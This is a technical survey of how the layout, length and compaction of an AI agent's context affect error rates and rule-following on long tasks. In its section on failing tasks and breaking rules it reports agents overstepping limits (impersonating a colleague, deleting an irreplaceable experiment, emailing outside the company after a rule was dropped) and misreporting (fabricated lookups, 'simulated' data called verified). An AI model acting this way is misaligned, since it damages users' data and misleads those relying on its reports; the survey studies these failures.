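# How the Organization of an AI Agent's Context Affects Its Reliability on Long Tasks

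## What an agent's context contains and how errors build up over a long task

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by letting a language model choose actions one after another, such as opening a file, running a command or searching the web. At each step, the model reads one finite document, the *context*, and writes text that specifies the next action. The context holds the model's instructions, the results of earlier actions and its own earlier output. The model's choice depends only on this document and what it learned in training. Over several hundred steps, the context can grow to the length of a book, much of it out of date, so developers have to decide what to keep in it, in what order, and what to move into notes kept elsewhere. Those decisions may affect how often the agent makes mistakes and how well it follows a user's rules.

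### The agent loop

Most agents run some version of a loop that a method named ReAct introduced in 2023: the model writes a thought, takes an action, and reads an observation of what the action did. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of 27 papers, describe it as still the dominant design. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how it runs inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

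1. The *harness*, the software around the model, assembles the context and sends it to the model.
2. The model produces either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command that lists the files in a directory.
3. The harness runs the command and appends the request and its result to the end of the context.
4. The harness sends the whole lengthened text back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model stops asking for tools.

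The model retains nothing between calls, so Codex resends the entire conversation each time, with the new material at the end. One user request can trigger hundreds of tool calls. The full sequence of outputs, calls and results on one task is the agent's *trajectory*. The trajectory cannot grow in the context forever because every model has a *context window*, a limit on the number of tokens (units of text, often a word or part of a word) that the context can hold. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter substitute, a step called compaction.

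### Inside and outside the context

A Codex context opens with a system message, definitions of the available tools and standing instructions for the model. It then includes a description of what the agent may do without asking, any instructions the user keeps on file (general ones before specific ones), and the current directory. The user's request follows. Other writers call most of this opening material the *system prompt*, and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the agent puts it at the front of the context at every call.

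After that, the context fills mainly with tool results. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examined runs of recent agents, including ones built on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that tool results made up the largest share of the context and kept growing. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) reports that operations that read files and code consumed 76.1% of the tokens in one small coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A user's rule such as "ask before deleting" is only a handful of tokens, and a few hours into a task it may share the context with a hundred thousand others, nearly all of them file contents and command output.

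Everything else is outside the context, including files the agent has not opened, the rest of a database, text the harness has removed, and notes on disk. The agent can reach these only through a tool call that copies some of their text into the context. The copy does not update, so if someone edits a file after the agent has read it, the context still holds the old version.

A mechanism called *attention* determines how much each part of the context affects the next token. For each position, the model scores the earlier positions for relevance, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. It does this many times, in parallel and in successive layers, with different weights each time. Because the weights add up to one, any weight given to new text leaves less for earlier text, so an old instruction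 can lose influence while it is still in the context. The scores depend on order and distance as well as meaning, so the position of a piece of text can also affect its influence.

### How small error rates compound

Suppose a task takes *n* steps, every step must be right, and each is right with probability *p*, regardless of how earlier steps went. The chance of finishing without an error is then *p* to the power *n*.

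| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | Falls below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | about 0 | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% | 693 steps |

The same formula gives the longest task an agent can finish at a chosen success rate. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) states it as *n* = log(*q*) / log(1 − *ε*), where *n* is the number of steps, *q* the chosen success rate and *ε* the error rate per step. When *ε* is small, *n* is roughly −log(*q*)/*ε*, so cutting the error rate tenfold lets the agent take on tasks about ten times as long, even if the improvement on a single step looks trivial.

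Toby Ord applied this idea to real agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute of work (measured by how long a human would need), its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. The tasks it completes 80% of the time should then be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. In the measurements from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they were between a sixth and a quarter as long. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-risk model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and accepted a new analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds.

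That conclusion may not follow either. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of this kind cannot show whether risk rises or falls within a task, because tasks differ in difficulty. If half the tasks in a pool carry a 5% risk of failure at every step and half carry 0.1%, the average risk starts at about 2.5% per step. After 50 steps, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, so nearly all the remaining attempts are at easy tasks and the average has dropped to about 0.5%, although the risk within each task never changed. To learn how errors build up, researchers have to examine what happens during the runs.

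### Why the steps are not independent

For one thing, *p* depends on *n*. Zhao gave a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic in which every step uses the previous result. In a pilot with 100 chains and eight attempts at each, the model got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 attempts. When the same 24 steps began a 48-step chain, it got them all right in 573 of 800. Most of the drop seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The experiment involved no tools, so it is only indirect evidence about agents.

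Errors also stay in the context, where the model reads them again at every later step. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 trajectories from software engineering, computer use and science. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this clustering must come from hard tasks, which produce runs of errors whatever the context holds. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) raise this caution in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, but they also cite an experiment in which errors planted in a model's history lowered its later accuracy.

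However, agents also repair mistakes. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Failure as a Process* that 71% of successful coding runs had recovered from at least one error. Weak models repair much less. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B later corrected about 19% of its erroneous steps.

Wang and colleagues give a simple model of how much repair helps. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability *q*, and a contaminated run returns to clean with probability *r* or fails permanently with probability *b*. With *q* at 3% and *b* at 5%, a run without any repair has about a 5% chance of being clean after 100 steps. If *r* is 25%, the chance rises to about 60%, because only about one error in six, *b*/(*b* + *r*), now ends in failure. This lowers the effective failure rate from 3% per step to around 0.5%. These numbers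 are illustrative, but they suggest that whether an agent finds its own errors can matter as much as how often it makes them.

### Where errors enter real runs

Wang and colleagues also traced errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents share a task. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure, the point where the failure became visible, and any evidence in between that contradicted the error. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. Of the faults, 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a lookup that no agent had performed. In 71 runs, the fault first corrupted what the study calls task and knowledge state, such as a plan, a fact sheet, or a belief about what a web page showed.

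The trajectory often contained evidence against the error before the failure appeared. This happened in 68 runs, but agents acted on the evidence in only 7 of them. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. Even when an agent or a tool flagged a problem, no response fully removed the error. Typically, a new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief.

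The study has weaknesses. Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, and Wang and colleagues report no agreement check between these labels and new ones from human annotators. However, the origin Claude labeled fell within one step of an existing human label in 52 of the 88 runs where they could compare the two. Many of the runs were also short, with a median of 9 steps in the larger group. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it cannot show whether successful runs ignore evidence just as often.

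Zhao and colleagues have better data on that last point, from 1,184 failed and 610 successful coding runs with labels that human annotators reviewed and finalized. The median failed run had 27 steps, with the decisive error at step 7 and the first visible sign of trouble around step 16. Error signals appeared about equally often in failed and successful runs, but agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. The models date from 2025 and failed most of the tasks, so these rates probably don't apply to current agents.

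The breakdown of causes gives a rough idea of which failures rearranging the context could fix. In about 23% of the failed runs, the agent had already received the text it needed but ignored or forgot a stated requirement (14.9%), misread output (4.4%), or pressed on against contrary evidence (4.1%). Another 30.7% of failures began with an assumption the agent never checked, and 24.0% with missing knowledge. Rearranging the context doesn't directly supply the missing checks or knowledge, though a well-placed reminder to check might help with the assumptions.

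### Failing the task and breaking the rules

An agent can fail by not reaching the goal or by pursuing it in a way the user has forbidden. Wang and colleagues formalize this distinction using a goal condition *G* and a set of authorized actions *A*. Completion requires only that *G* holds in the final state. Compliant completion also requires that every action belongs to *A* and that the task's other fixed conditions hold.

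In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated company failed on both counts. It had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Other agents complete their tasks but still do damage. Rahman and colleagues describe a run that passed its final check although the agent, short of disk space, had deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. Their audit found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. Not every unsafe action breaks a written rule, but a test of the final state would also fail to detect those that do.

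The compounding formula describes broken rules better than it describes failed tasks in one respect. A rule about irreversible actions, such as sending an email, has to hold every time, because the agent cannot undo a violation the way it can fix a bug it introduced earlier.

An agent also loses rules more easily than goals. According to *The Missing Boundary* (2026), an agent may retain its task but lose the limits on what it may do, because summaries of progress naturally record what the agent has done and what remains. In one case, the agent still knew it had to restore a failed service and how to do it, but no longer had the instruction to wait for the release owner's approval.

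An agent that breaks a rule it once followed may be showing either of two problems:

- *Instruction drift*: the rule is still in the context, but the agent follows it less and less.
- *Constraint loss*: the rule has disappeared from the context, so the agent can no longer read it.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gives an example of constraint loss. An assistant has a standing rule never to email anyone outside the company, and it correctly refuses to send a contract to an external lawyer. The harness then compacts the conversation, and the summary omits the rule. When asked again, the same model sends the contract. From the outside this looks just like drift, but the two can be distinguished by checking whether the text of the rule was in the context when the agent acted. Moving or repeating a rule may counter drift, whereas constraint loss calls for protecting the rule from deletion or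 putting it back.

### What a designer can vary

The builder of an agent can change four things about the text the model works from: its *position* in the context, its *amount*, its *form* (verbatim output, a summary, a checklist) and its *place of storage* (the agent's own context, another agent's context, or a file). A single technique usually changes several of them. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) keeps recent tool results in full, makes older ones eligible for masking once the context passes a threshold, and eventually moves them to disk, leaving a reference behind. This reduces the amount of text, changes its form and relocates the original. If such an agent then makes fewer mistakes, it is impossible to tell from the improvement alone which change was responsible.

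Cost also affects where instructions go in the context. A model provider can reuse earlier computation only while the beginning of the context stays exactly the same. Bolin reports that, for this reason, when a user changes the agent's permissions midway, Codex generally leaves the original message alone and appends a new one. The current permissions therefore end up near the end of the context to save money, regardless of how that position affects reliability.

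## Why information in the middle of the context is used less well

The position of a piece of text in the context can change how well a model uses it, even if nothing else changes. The best-known of these *position effects* is *lost in the middle*, in which models use information in the middle of the context less well than the same information at either end. A plot of accuracy against position is U-shaped. The name comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), in which Liu, Lin and colleagues moved one useful passage to different positions in an otherwise fixed context and recorded how often models answered correctly.

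### The original experiments

The main task resembles the work of a search assistant. Liu and colleagues took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each answered in a known Wikipedia paragraph. For every question, they built a context of 10, 20 or 30 short passages, followed by the question. One passage contained the answer. The others were distractors, the passages that a search system ranked most relevant to the question among those that lacked the answer. The researchers then changed only the position of the answering passage. For comparison, they also ran each model with the answering passage alone, and with no passages, so that it had to rely on its training.

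*Lost in the Middle* gives these scores for 20 passages, or about 2,900 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo:

| Model | No passages | 1st place | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Answering passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 88.3% |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3% | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 76.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 81.9% |
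| LongChat-13B | 35.0% | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 83.4% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 22 points lower when the answering passage was tenth than when it was first. With that passage tenth or fifteenth, it did worse than with no passages at all. The other three models always did better with the passages than without. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct varied by less than five points across positions, while LongChat-13B had a large advantage with the answering passage at the start but almost none with it at the end. Even with the answering passage in the best position, scores were well below those with that passage alone. The next section covers this effect of added text.

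Liu and colleagues used a simpler task to test whether the models could locate text at all. They gave the models 75, 140 or 300 key-value pairs of random identifiers and asked for the value that belonged to one key. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length. The longer-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy when the pair was in the worst position, but reached 100% on 300 pairs when the key appeared both before and after the list. A model of this type can't look ahead while it processes the list, so it can pick out the match along the way only if it has already seen the key. The same change barely helped with the Wikipedia questions.

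Several checks ruled out simple explanations for the U-shaped accuracy curve. Shuffling the distractors and telling the model that their order was random did not remove it. The curve also appeared in MPT-30B before the model was trained to follow instructions, and that training reduced the gap between the best and worst positions from nearly 10 points to about 4. The smallest Llama-2 model was more accurate only when the information was at the end of the context, while the two larger ones were more accurate when it was at either end. The most suggestive exception was Flan-UL2, whose encoder reads text in both directions. Its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points across positions when the input was no longer than the sequences in its training, but the U-shaped curve returned with longer inputs.

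### How early tokens gain influence

Most language models use a *causal mask*, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. They also have dozens of layers, and each layer mixes the outputs of the one below. Information from the first token can therefore reach the last token directly or through any of the tokens in between, while information from a token near the end has few such routes.

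For example, suppose a context has four tokens, and each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. The table shows the share that each token then contributes to the last one, from which the model predicts the next word. The bottom row adds a feature explained below.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
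| Two layers | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Two layers, half of each token passed on unchanged | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

With two layers, the first token's share doubles because the tokens that the last token reads already contain information from the first. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result for attention-only networks. As the number of layers *t* grows, the first token's share approaches 100%, whatever the text means. The share of the token in place *j* is at most *C*(1 − (*j* − 1)*ε*)^*t*, where *C* and *ε* are constants between 0 and 1, so later tokens lose their share faster.

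### How position encodings favor nearby tokens

A model also needs information about how far apart two tokens are, which comes from a *position encoding*. One kind, ALiBi, lowers the attention score in proportion to the distance between the tokens. A more common kind, RoPE, takes the vectors used to compute the score and rotates each by an angle that depends on its token's position. Within a layer, both tend to reduce attention to distant tokens, but RoPE does so much more gently.

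Over many layers this preference competes with the pull of the causal mask. For a penalty of *m* per token, Wu and colleagues found that a token at distance *x* has an influence of roughly

(*t* + *x*)! / (*t*! *x*!) × e^(−*mx*).

The fraction counts the routes through the layers, and the exponential is the accumulated penalty. Influence peaks about *t* / (e^*m* − 1) tokens back. With 24 layers, that is about 230 tokens for a penalty of 0.1 and about 2,400 for a penalty of 0.01. More layers therefore shift influence toward the start of the context, and a stronger penalty shifts it toward the end.

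This curve has a single peak, so it doesn't produce a U by itself. To look for the source of the U, Wu and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of eight labeled items followed by a query that matched one of them. The network had to give the matching item's label. When the match was equally likely to be anywhere, the trained networks favored the start, more strongly with more layers, and no U appeared. When the match was always the first or the last item, networks with position encodings did worst in the middle. No other bias they put into the training data had this effect. On this account, the U requires training data in which attending to both ends helps. Ordinary text may well meet this condition, since a document's subject often appears early and the next word depends heavily on the last few sentences, but the experiment can't confirm this because it used artificial data.

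### Whether the U exists before training

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that the middle of the context is at a disadvantage even without training data. The argument depends on *residual connections*, which Wu and colleagues' theorem leaves out. In a real model, each layer adds its result to a token's existing representation instead of replacing it, so part of every token passes upward unchanged. The bottom row of the table above shows that if half of each token passes through each layer unchanged, the last token accounts for 39% of the influence on its own representation, the first accounts for 26%, and the two in between account for less.

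The general case works the same way. Before training, the attention scores are random and average out to an even spread, so the table's assumption holds approximately. Let *M* be the matrix that averages over all tokens so far, *I* the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and *α* the weight of attention relative to the residual connection. One layer is then *N* = (1 − *α*)*I* + *αM*, and *H* layers are *N*^*H*. In a long context, let *x* run from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Attention without residual connections gives a token at *x* an influence of

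(ln 1/*x*)^(*H* − 1) / (*H* − 1)!,

which grows without limit toward the start and shrinks to nothing toward the end. Residual connections add a spike of size (1 − *α*)^*H* at the last token and some influence in between.

Chowdhury checked this on an untrained 24-layer model, Qwen2-0.5B, with 2,048 tokens of context. The ranking of positions by measured influence had a correlation of 0.99 with the predicted ranking. Removing RoPE made almost no difference, because rotating random vectors leaves them random. The shape was still present after training, and the ratio of the highest influence to the lowest had grown from about 100 to about 1,000.

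The two papers disagree about what the architecture does by itself. Wu and colleagues argue that the mask favors the start of the context, while the advantage of the end comes from position encodings and training data. Chowdhury argues that residual connections give the end its advantage from the outset, and that flattening the position encodings does not address the cause.

Chowdhury's result concerns only influence, measured by how strongly a small change to an input token would alter the model's final representation. There is no accuracy to compare it with, because an untrained model can't answer questions. The shape is also a poor match for the one that Liu and colleagues found. Apart from the spike at the very last token, influence in the formula falls steadily from start to end, so it is lowest just before the last token rather than at the midpoint. (In the table, token 3 has the lowest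 share.) The spike must widen before it can favor a whole passage near the end, and Chowdhury finds that training widens it by spreading the high influence over the last 10–15% of the tokens.

In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026), Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues combine the two accounts. They derive a pull toward the start from the mask, and pulls toward the end from residual connections and from encodings that favor recent tokens. They estimate the strength of the residual connections separately for each layer of a trained model. With these estimates, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09 across 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.62 for Wu and colleagues' attention-only version. Chowdhury fairly objects that numbers taken from trained models can't separate the effects of architecture from those of training,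 but the better fit suggests that residual connections are part of the explanation.

### The U changes as the window fills

Later tests of the "lost in the middle" effect gave conflicting results. Some found no effect with contexts of around 100,000 tokens, whereas the early studies that found one had used at most about 6,000. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (*Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, 2025) suspected that the effect depended on the share of the context window in use. They tested six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, filled between 6% and 100% of each window, and put the relevant text at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text.

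The U-shaped pattern was strongest when the input filled up to half the context window. Beyond that, the advantage of text at the beginning faded, while the advantage of text at the end remained. With a full window, Llama-3-70B reasoned best about text at the end, less well about text in the middle, and worst about text at the beginning. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, found a similar pattern. Models generally did better with text near the end, and in long inputs they often did better with text in the middle than at the start.

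This pattern matters for agents because their standing instructions are at the start of the context. If it carries over, those instructions lose the advantage of their position as the task becomes long. The cause is uncertain. Veseli and colleagues suggest that models may have trained mostly on short sequences. If so, a model trained on more long sequences could behave differently. Many harnesses also compact the context before the window is full, so an agent may spend little time at the context lengths where models use the beginning least well.

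### One fact or many

Most of an agent's work requires finding several facts, which is harder than finding one. An agent might need an error message, the function that caused it and a requirement from the user's first message. Small effects of position can compound across these facts. If a model finds each fact 99% of the time at the ends of the context but 95% of the time in the middle, its chance of finding all ten facts it needs drops from about 90% to 60%.

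The distance between the facts also matters. *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces LongPiBench, a benchmark in which each problem has ten relevant pieces of information. The tasks are finding rows in a large table, finding Wikipedia passages, and writing code from long documentation. One set of tests kept the ten pieces together and moved the block through 16 positions. Another started with the pieces side by side and spread them apart in 16 steps until they were evenly spaced through the context.

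Moving the block had little effect on the commercial and larger open models when they searched tables or Wikipedia, but it still affected the coding task. Performance dipped severely in the middle for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, and much less for the 14-billion version. Spreading the pieces apart hurt every kind of model. In the two search tasks, performance dropped sharply once the pieces were separated, then declined more slowly. In the coding task, it varied by 20–30% between spacings. Larger models did only slightly better, and Tian and colleagues say they can't explain either effect. The nine models date from 2024, so the numbers are old, but the finding is a reason not to treat a flat curve for single facts as proof that position no longer matters.

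Models have trouble combining facts partly because they have trouble finding them. Veseli and colleagues paired each reasoning question with a lookup question about one of the facts it required. Depending on the model, accuracy on the reasoning question was 72–82% when the model got the lookup right and 35–52% when it got the lookup wrong, where random guessing would score about 50%. When the lookup was correct, position affected reasoning much less, and for some models almost not at all. A technique that helps an agent find the right text may therefore improve its reasoning too.

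### Reordering the text and changing its position numbers

If a model favors some positions, one remedy is to put the important text there. Yi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Basin*, found that models pay more attention to the first and last items in a list of documents or examples than to those in between. Their method measures, once per model, how much attention the model gives to each position in a list. For each new question, it then sorts the retrieved documents so that the most relevant one is in the position that gets the most attention. They report substantial gains across ten models on questions that require several documents and on learning from examples in the prompt.

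An agent's trajectory is hard to reorder because its order records what happened. A test failure before an edit means something different from one after it. Moving old text also loses the savings from reusing earlier computation. Reordering seems more practical within a single tool result, such as a list of search hits, before it enters the context.

A different remedy leaves the text in place and changes the position numbers given to the model's positional encoding. Zehle and Aßenmacher (2026), in *Can Calibration of Positional Encodings Enhance Long Context Utilization?*, tried three ways to do this. The most successful, which they named Moses, skips 10,000 position numbers halfway through the documents, so the documents stay in the same order but none has a number from the middle of the range.

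They repeated Liu and colleagues' task with 100 passages, about 16,000 tokens, on two models:

| Model | First place | Middle | Last place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.5% | 33.4% | 44.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with Moses | 50.1% | 50.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 56.9% | 53.1% | 56.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B with Moses | 54.4% | 51.9% | 55.1% |

Moses nearly removed the effect of position in Llama and raised its score even when the information was at the end of the context, so it must have fixed something besides position bias. It changed little in Qwen. But on a task that combined two facts hidden in 8,000 tokens of other text, Moses raised Qwen's accuracy from 25.3% to 38.3% and lowered Llama's from 12.5% to 10.8%. The other two methods lowered accuracy on this task even without irrelevant text.

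The Llama result is hard to reconcile with the view that position encodings are only a symptom, at least in a trained model. But the remedy isn't ready for general use, because its benefit depends so much on the model and the task. It also requires control over the model's internals, which developers who rent a model from a provider don't have.

### How much of the effect remains in 2026

The best recent evidence comes from Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*. They put a school-level math problem either at the end of the context or in the middle, and filled the rest with one of several kinds of text. In one condition the filler was other math problems with worked solutions, and in another it was other problems without solutions. Of the nine models, four were recent flagship releases:

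| Model | Worked solutions, 64,000 tokens: end / middle | Unanswered problems, 8,000 tokens: end / middle | Unanswered problems, copies in the middle and at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% / 96% | 100% / 68% | 96% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% / 98% | 100% / 64% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% / 96% | 98% / 78% | 98% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% / 68% | 100% / 44% | 100% |

Each figure is based on only 50 problems, so differences of a few points are not meaningful. Three of the four models show no clear effect even at 64,000 tokens when the filler is worked solutions. When the filler is unanswered problems, all four lose at least 20 points at 8,000 tokens, and the losses persist in longer contexts.

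Liu and colleagues moved the evidence and kept the question at the end, whereas Zhang and colleagues moved the question itself. In the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers for problems in the middle matched the answer to another problem in the context, compared with 22% for problems at the end, so the models had often solved the wrong problem. Some of the loss may therefore come from uncertainty about which problem to solve, since the last question in a text is usually the one to answer. Putting a copy of the problem at the end would remove that uncertainty and also make up for any weakness in reading the middle, so the recovery in the last column doesn't favor either explanation.

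The effect also varies a lot among the older models. With worked solutions at 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash fell from 96% at the end to 8% in the middle, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 98% in both places. Both use causal attention, so the mask alone can't determine the size of the effect. Training probably accounts for much of the difference. Reasoning before the answer could also help, because a model that restates the problem puts a fresh copy at the end of the context. But GLM-5.1 showed no loss among the worked solutions even with reasoning turned off.

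*Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports that Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-v3.2-chat found stated facts almost perfectly at every depth in the context, while ChatGPT-5-mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% at the exact midpoint. Claude-4.5-haiku had the clearest U-shaped curve. When it had to draw an inference from the text, its accuracy fell to nearly 50% in the middle and recovered toward the end. These are mostly small, inexpensive models, the kind a developer might use for the routine parts of an agent's work.

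Together, the two studies suggest that position hardly affects simple lookup in the better models of 2026, but can still matter a lot when the model must draw inferences or pick out its task from similar text. The size of the effect in the largest current models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI is uncertain because neither study includes them. Scores on coding and agent benchmarks don't settle the question, since they don't show whether failures cluster around information in the middle. Zhang and colleagues found such benchmarks in the main results tables for all four flagship releases above, but none of the seven families of long-context tests they looked for.

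### From a static test to an agent

In all these experiments, a researcher writes the context and the model answers once. Only the position of the information changes, so the experiments give strong evidence that position affects how well the model uses it. An agent's own trajectory doesn't allow this comparison, because text in the middle is also older than text at the end. Older text is more likely to be out of date, so an agent may be right to disregard it.

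In other ways, the tests are easier than an agent's work. A test question identifies what the model should look for. But when an agent is about to delete a file, the latest tool result may contain no reminder of the rule "ask before deleting", so the agent has to recall the rule unprompted at every relevant step.

However, an agent can retrieve information again by searching its files or reopening a document. The harness adds the result to the end of the context, where models tend to use text best. This helps only if the agent realizes that it is missing something. Section 1 described runs in which an agent's input already contained the evidence against an error, but no agent mentioned it.

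An instruction's relative position also changes as the agent works. If a user adds a rule when the context is 20,000 tokens long, the rule starts at the end. It is in the middle once the context reaches 40,000 tokens, and a tenth of the way in at 200,000. The updated permissions that Codex appends to the conversation also move away from the end as new tool results are added. An instruction given partway through a task may therefore be in a worse position than one in the system prompt, at least while the context window is less than half full. The pattern may change again when a model summarizes its context, which a later section covers.

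These experiments scored answers, not whether a model broke a rule, so they are direct evidence about failing the task but only indirect evidence about violating side constraints. Zhang and colleagues' test comes closest to measuring rule-breaking because it moves an instruction rather than a fact, but that instruction is the goal itself and sets no limit on how to reach it. Its most useful result for a designer is that, at 8,000 tokens, an extra copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models to within 4 points of their normal score. A second copy in the middle helped some models a lot and others hardly at all. At 64,000 tokens, Zhang and colleagues tried the extra copy at the end on four of the older models. Two recovered fully, and the other two remained 10 and 12 points short.

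## How length and clutter degrade performance

As an agent works, its context grows, and models tend to do worse in a longer context even when the information they need is still there. This decline, called *context rot*, has at least three causes: the number of tokens, text that distracts from the relevant part, and the model's own earlier mistakes. If the problem is length, deleting almost anything helps, but if it is distractors or old mistakes, the developer has to delete those in particular.

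### Length without distraction

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do worse in long contexts even when they can find the relevant text. They split short problems into evidence and a question, then inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the two. The evidence stayed in one piece at the start of the context, where it should be easy to find. In a separate run, they asked the model to copy out the evidence and the question, and counted any difference from the original as a failure.

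At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, as many as it did without the essays. Its accuracy on the same set still fell from 63% to 39%. The researchers then made the filler less and less distracting. They replaced the essays with blank space, moved the blank space in front of the evidence so that evidence and question were adjacent, and finally *masked* the filler, so that the model couldn't attend to it at all. The table gives Llama's short-context score and the change, in percentage points, at 30,000 tokens:

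| Task | Short context | Essays in between | Blank space in between | Blank space before both | Masked filler in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 of 50 listed numbers | 96% | −85 | −48 | −20 | −50 |
| School-level math | 88% | −12 | −7 | −7 | −20 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 63% | −24 | −20 | −19 | −21 |

The losses in the last two columns probably have different causes. With masked filler, the model reads the same text as in the short version and only the position numbers differ, so the distance between evidence and question must cause the loss. Du and colleagues attribute it to a bias toward certain positions that models acquire in training. When blank space comes before both the evidence and the question, the distance between them doesn't change, and Llama's position encoding registers only relative distance. The loss in that case probably comes from attention to the blank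 tokens.

The copying test shows that the model can retrieve the evidence when asked to, but not that it does so while solving the problem. Du and colleagues propose a remedy that works whether or not it does. The model first copies out the relevant text, then solves the problem in a fresh context that contains only the copy. This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 36% to 67% on math problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays.

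Larger models lost much less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost nothing on the addition task, 1 point on the multiple-choice questions and 7 on math, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on math. (Claude's results include a 68-point loss on the multiple-choice questions, but they may contain an error, because they list identical figures for two different tasks.) The 2026 flagship models in the previous section also solved nearly all the math problems at the end of a long context. Length alone therefore seems to do little harm to strong models on easy problems, though it might do more on harder ones.

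### Text that resembles the answer

The content of the extra text matters more consistently. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, July 2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three researchers work at Chroma, which sells search technology for AI applications and so would benefit if developers concluded that they should keep contexts short. In the main test, models answered a question about one sentence hidden in a long text, at eight text lengths and eleven positions. The sentence's position made no notable difference, but accuracy fell as the text got longer, and it fell faster when the sentence was less similar in meaning to the question.

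In a test of distractors, models had to find the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. The correct sentence recommended writing every week. The distractors gave the best tip from a college professor, the worst advice from the same classmate, or advice that the narrator no longer believed in. Adding one distractor lowered accuracy, adding four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer contexts. Claude models often answered that the information wasn't there, while GPT models tended to give a confident wrong answer. A wrong answer is probably worse for an agent, because later steps rely on it, whereas a missing answer may prompt another search.

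All 18 models that Hong and colleagues tested were better at finding a hidden sentence in essays whose sentences had been shuffled than in coherent essays. The researchers had expected the opposite, because the hidden sentence interrupts the argument of a coherent essay. Length and vocabulary were the same in both versions, so the arrangement of the irrelevant text must have caused the difference. Hong and colleagues suspect that structure changes how the model distributes attention, but they didn't test a mechanism. Shuffling an agent's context isn't a solution, because shuffled source code is useless. But the result suggests that tests with random filler underestimate how much irrelevant text harms the performance of agents, whose contexts consist largely of coherent files and logs.

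A more realistic comparison used 306 questions about past conversations with a chatbot. Each model answered them once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every family of models did better with the short version, and a gap remained when the models reasoned before answering. The full history is both longer and more distracting, so this test can't separate the two effects.

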